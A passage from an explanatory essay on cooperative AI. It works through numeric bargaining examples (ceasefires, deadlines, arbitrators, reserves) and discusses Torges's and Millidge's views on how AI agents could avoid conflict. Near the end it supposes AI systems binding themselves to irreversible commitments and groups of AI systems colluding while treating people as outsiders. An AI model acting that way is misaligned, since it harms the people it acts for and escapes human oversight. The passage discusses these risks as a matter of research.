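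Suppose first that a ceasefire takes effect if the talks expire. The line between the two sides leaves A with 55 units and B with 35, and guarding it uses the other 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so neither has a reason to attack. They can still gain 10 units by settling, because a final agreement would make the guards unnecessary.

A ceasefire would also prevent the fight that A risked earlier by asking for 90 units when B's costs were hidden. With the ceasefire as the default, either kind of B would refuse less than 35, so A would ask for 65 and B would accept. A would get less under this rule than the 74 its gamble was worth on average, so it might try to keep the rule out of any environment where it had a say.

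The ceasefire line has to leave each side with at least what it could get by fighting. If the line left A with only 45 units, A would attack. The odds can also change. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, fighting is worth 60 to B, and B has no reason to respect a line that leaves it 35. A ceasefire also reduces the pressure to settle. If guarding the line used 10 units every day, two days of ceasefire would use as much as a fight destroys.

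A deadline that can be extended would help agents such as the Bilkent students, many of whom were still exchanging offers when their 90 seconds ran out. It could also stop agents from holding back their demands until the last moment, as they do in Ma and Manove's model. If every offer automatically gave the other side time to answer, an agent would gain nothing by waiting.

But agents could then prolong the talks with new offers until they had used up the surplus. Limiting the number of extensions creates a new last round, in which A can make its late demand. Ending the talks at random instead can cut off agents who are still bluffing, as Fanning found. Requiring both sides to agree to an extension wouldn't work when the deadline makes one side's final demand convincing, because that side would refuse.

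A neutral arbitrator could choose the division if A and B can't. Suppose it charges each side 3 units. Any award that gives A between 53 and 67 units before the fee leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting. The arbitrator can therefore misjudge the 60–40 split by up to 7 units without causing a war.

How the arbitrator decides also matters. If it splits the difference between the two demands, each agent gains half a unit for every extra unit it asks for, so both will demand everything and the arbitrator will award 50 to each. After the fee, A has 47 units, which is less than it expects from fighting. If the arbitrator must instead choose one of the two demands unchanged, an agent that asks for too much risks getting the other's terms, so both have a reason to be moderate.

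An arbitrator can't always replace enforcement. When only B knew whether it was weak or strong, no procedure could guarantee a peace that both sides would accept voluntarily. An arbitrator would need either hard evidence of B's strength or the power to hold both sides to its decision. With that power, a corrupt or faulty arbitrator could do as much damage as a war.

Finally, the rules could reserve some energy for talks, so that agents don't spend it all preparing to fight. Suppose A and B set aside 12 of their 100 units, enough for three rounds, and each round has a 25 percent chance of agreement. If they get back what they don't use, they keep 82.3 units on average, compared with 80 if they fight immediately. If they lose the unused part, they keep only 79.6, so the reserve makes them worse off.

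A reserve can also encourage delay if neither agent loses anything by using it. In Rubinstein's model, the agents agree on the first offer partly because waiting shrinks what they will share. A designer should therefore let the agents keep whatever they don't use. The reserve must also serve both sides equally, because if A's share runs out first, B can wait until A has to accept almost any terms.

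### Whether developers should act first

*Cooperative AI* is the study of how AI systems can find and keep agreements that benefit them and the people they act for. Much of the field's agenda comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. The paper groups the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Ceasefires and arbitrators are institutions in this sense.

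*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broader 2025 survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes between conflict, harmful collusion and failures to coordinate. Collusion is included because agents can cooperate at other people's expense, as cartels do. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses mainly on conflict, and its 2026 agenda includes work on safe Pareto improvements. The center considers designing more cooperative AI systems one of the most promising ways to prevent agents from deliberately causing great suffering.

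Researchers disagree about how much of this work has to happen before the systems exist. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) argues that developers should coordinate before their systems meet. He doesn't think it is enough for each system to do what its developer wants. In 1962, for example, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, but they still came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

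Greater intelligence might not be enough either. Two capable systems may use different rules for which bargains to accept. They may also start with different beliefs, so that one thinks its own threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. In neural networks, such differences could come from the random starting values or from the opponents each network trained against.

Torges thinks these mismatches are more likely when developers work separately, because a system learns to cooperate with its training partners. The pricing programs described earlier fit this, since they coordinated far less with partners from other training runs. Torges also points to differences between cultures in a game where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. Average offers by Western university students usually range from 42 to 48 percent, but across 15 small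 societies they ranged from 25 to 57 percent. There is some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less with each other, but he considers it weak because distrust of strangers could also explain the results.

His main reason for acting early is that developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. In an earlier example, the Nash solution gave A 60 units and B 40, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave them 63.3 and 36.7. Suppose two developers each think their system is equally likely to end up in A's position or B's. Each then expects 50 units under either rule, but only 40 if the systems use different rules and fight. So they have a strong reason to agree on a rule and don't mind which. Once they know their positions, A's developer will prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A 3.3 more units and B 3.3 fewer.

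The developers may lose this ignorance before they talk, since one that is clearly ahead might already expect to be in A's position. Torges's own simple model gives mixed results. If one developer moves first and the other can see its choice, the second should adapt, because a mismatch would harm both. But if they are racing closely, each may fix its choice before seeing the other's. If they release a series of systems, each may hold out, hoping the other will give way in the next version.

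Torges also suggests that nobody would need to police such an agreement, since breaking it harms both sides. Whether breaking it does harm both sides depends on how the other system responds. If B's system would accept 32 units to avoid a fight, A's developer could gain by secretly building a system that demands 68. To prevent this, the developers would need to inspect each other's training or build systems that refuse unfair demands. They probably couldn't write the same bargaining rule directly into two neural networks, so Torges expects them to coordinate on things like rewards and training environments. They could also build a single joint system, but they would still have to agree on its goals.

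Others reply that more capable successors will solve these problems better than people can. This is reasonable in theory, since such systems might understand bargaining far better than we do and might work out a fair rule together. Torges accepts this possibility but doubts that training will reliably produce systems that reason this way. A system might also inherit a fixed bargaining rule or commitment that prevents it from adopting a better one.

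He adds that the successors would have to agree on how to choose between their rules. Any method would favour one of them, so they would then have to agree on how to choose the method, and so on. This shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. A and B could toss a coin between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions, and even a somewhat unfair coin would be much better for both than losing 20 units in a war.

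The strongest reason to act early is that successors couldn't undo some decisions. The first AGIs might bind themselves before they are better at this kind of bargaining than human specialists, or people might build bad commitments into them. But a developer that fixes a detailed bargaining rule now could make the same mistake as an agent in a commitment race. It would be safer to train systems to consult people before making irreversible commitments, and to keep them able to accept a less destructive substitute for a fight. Developers could do both without knowing which division is fair.

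### Whether competition produces cooperation by itself

Torges mentions that compatible behaviour could also emerge through trial and error, without planning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more optimistic version of this case in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, responding to the worry that intense competition between AI systems would eliminate every value except the pursuit of power. In his view, human kindness and fairness came from competition. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so selection favours cooperation and the habits that protect it, such as anger at cheats.

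Limited energy can encourage cooperation. Millidge points out that an organism with a finite energy budget can't be good at everything, so different organisms specialise. If AI systems also specialised, they would have more to gain from trading with each other.

In Millidge's account, competition has this effect only when agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, ways to communicate and remember who cheated, and a limited ability to calculate. People follow general rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could do so might cooperate only when it calculated that cooperating would benefit it. Large gaps in power would also be a problem, though Millidge thinks an agent stronger than any single rival may still need allies if it is weaker than all of them together.

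The Southampton programs show how this process can go wrong. Competition rewarded cooperation in that tournament, but the ordinary members of the winning team cooperated with their teammates and defected against everyone else. A group of AI systems that became good at cooperating in this way might treat people as outsiders.

Learning through competition also takes many rounds, and it works only if the agents, or the people who train them, can adjust after a failure. The soldiers in the trenches had months to learn what the other side would tolerate, and a mistake usually killed a few soldiers rather than the whole army. But two powerful AI systems might destroy most of what they were fighting over in their first serious conflict. A designer who relies on competition to teach cooperation should therefore keep the early conflicts small.
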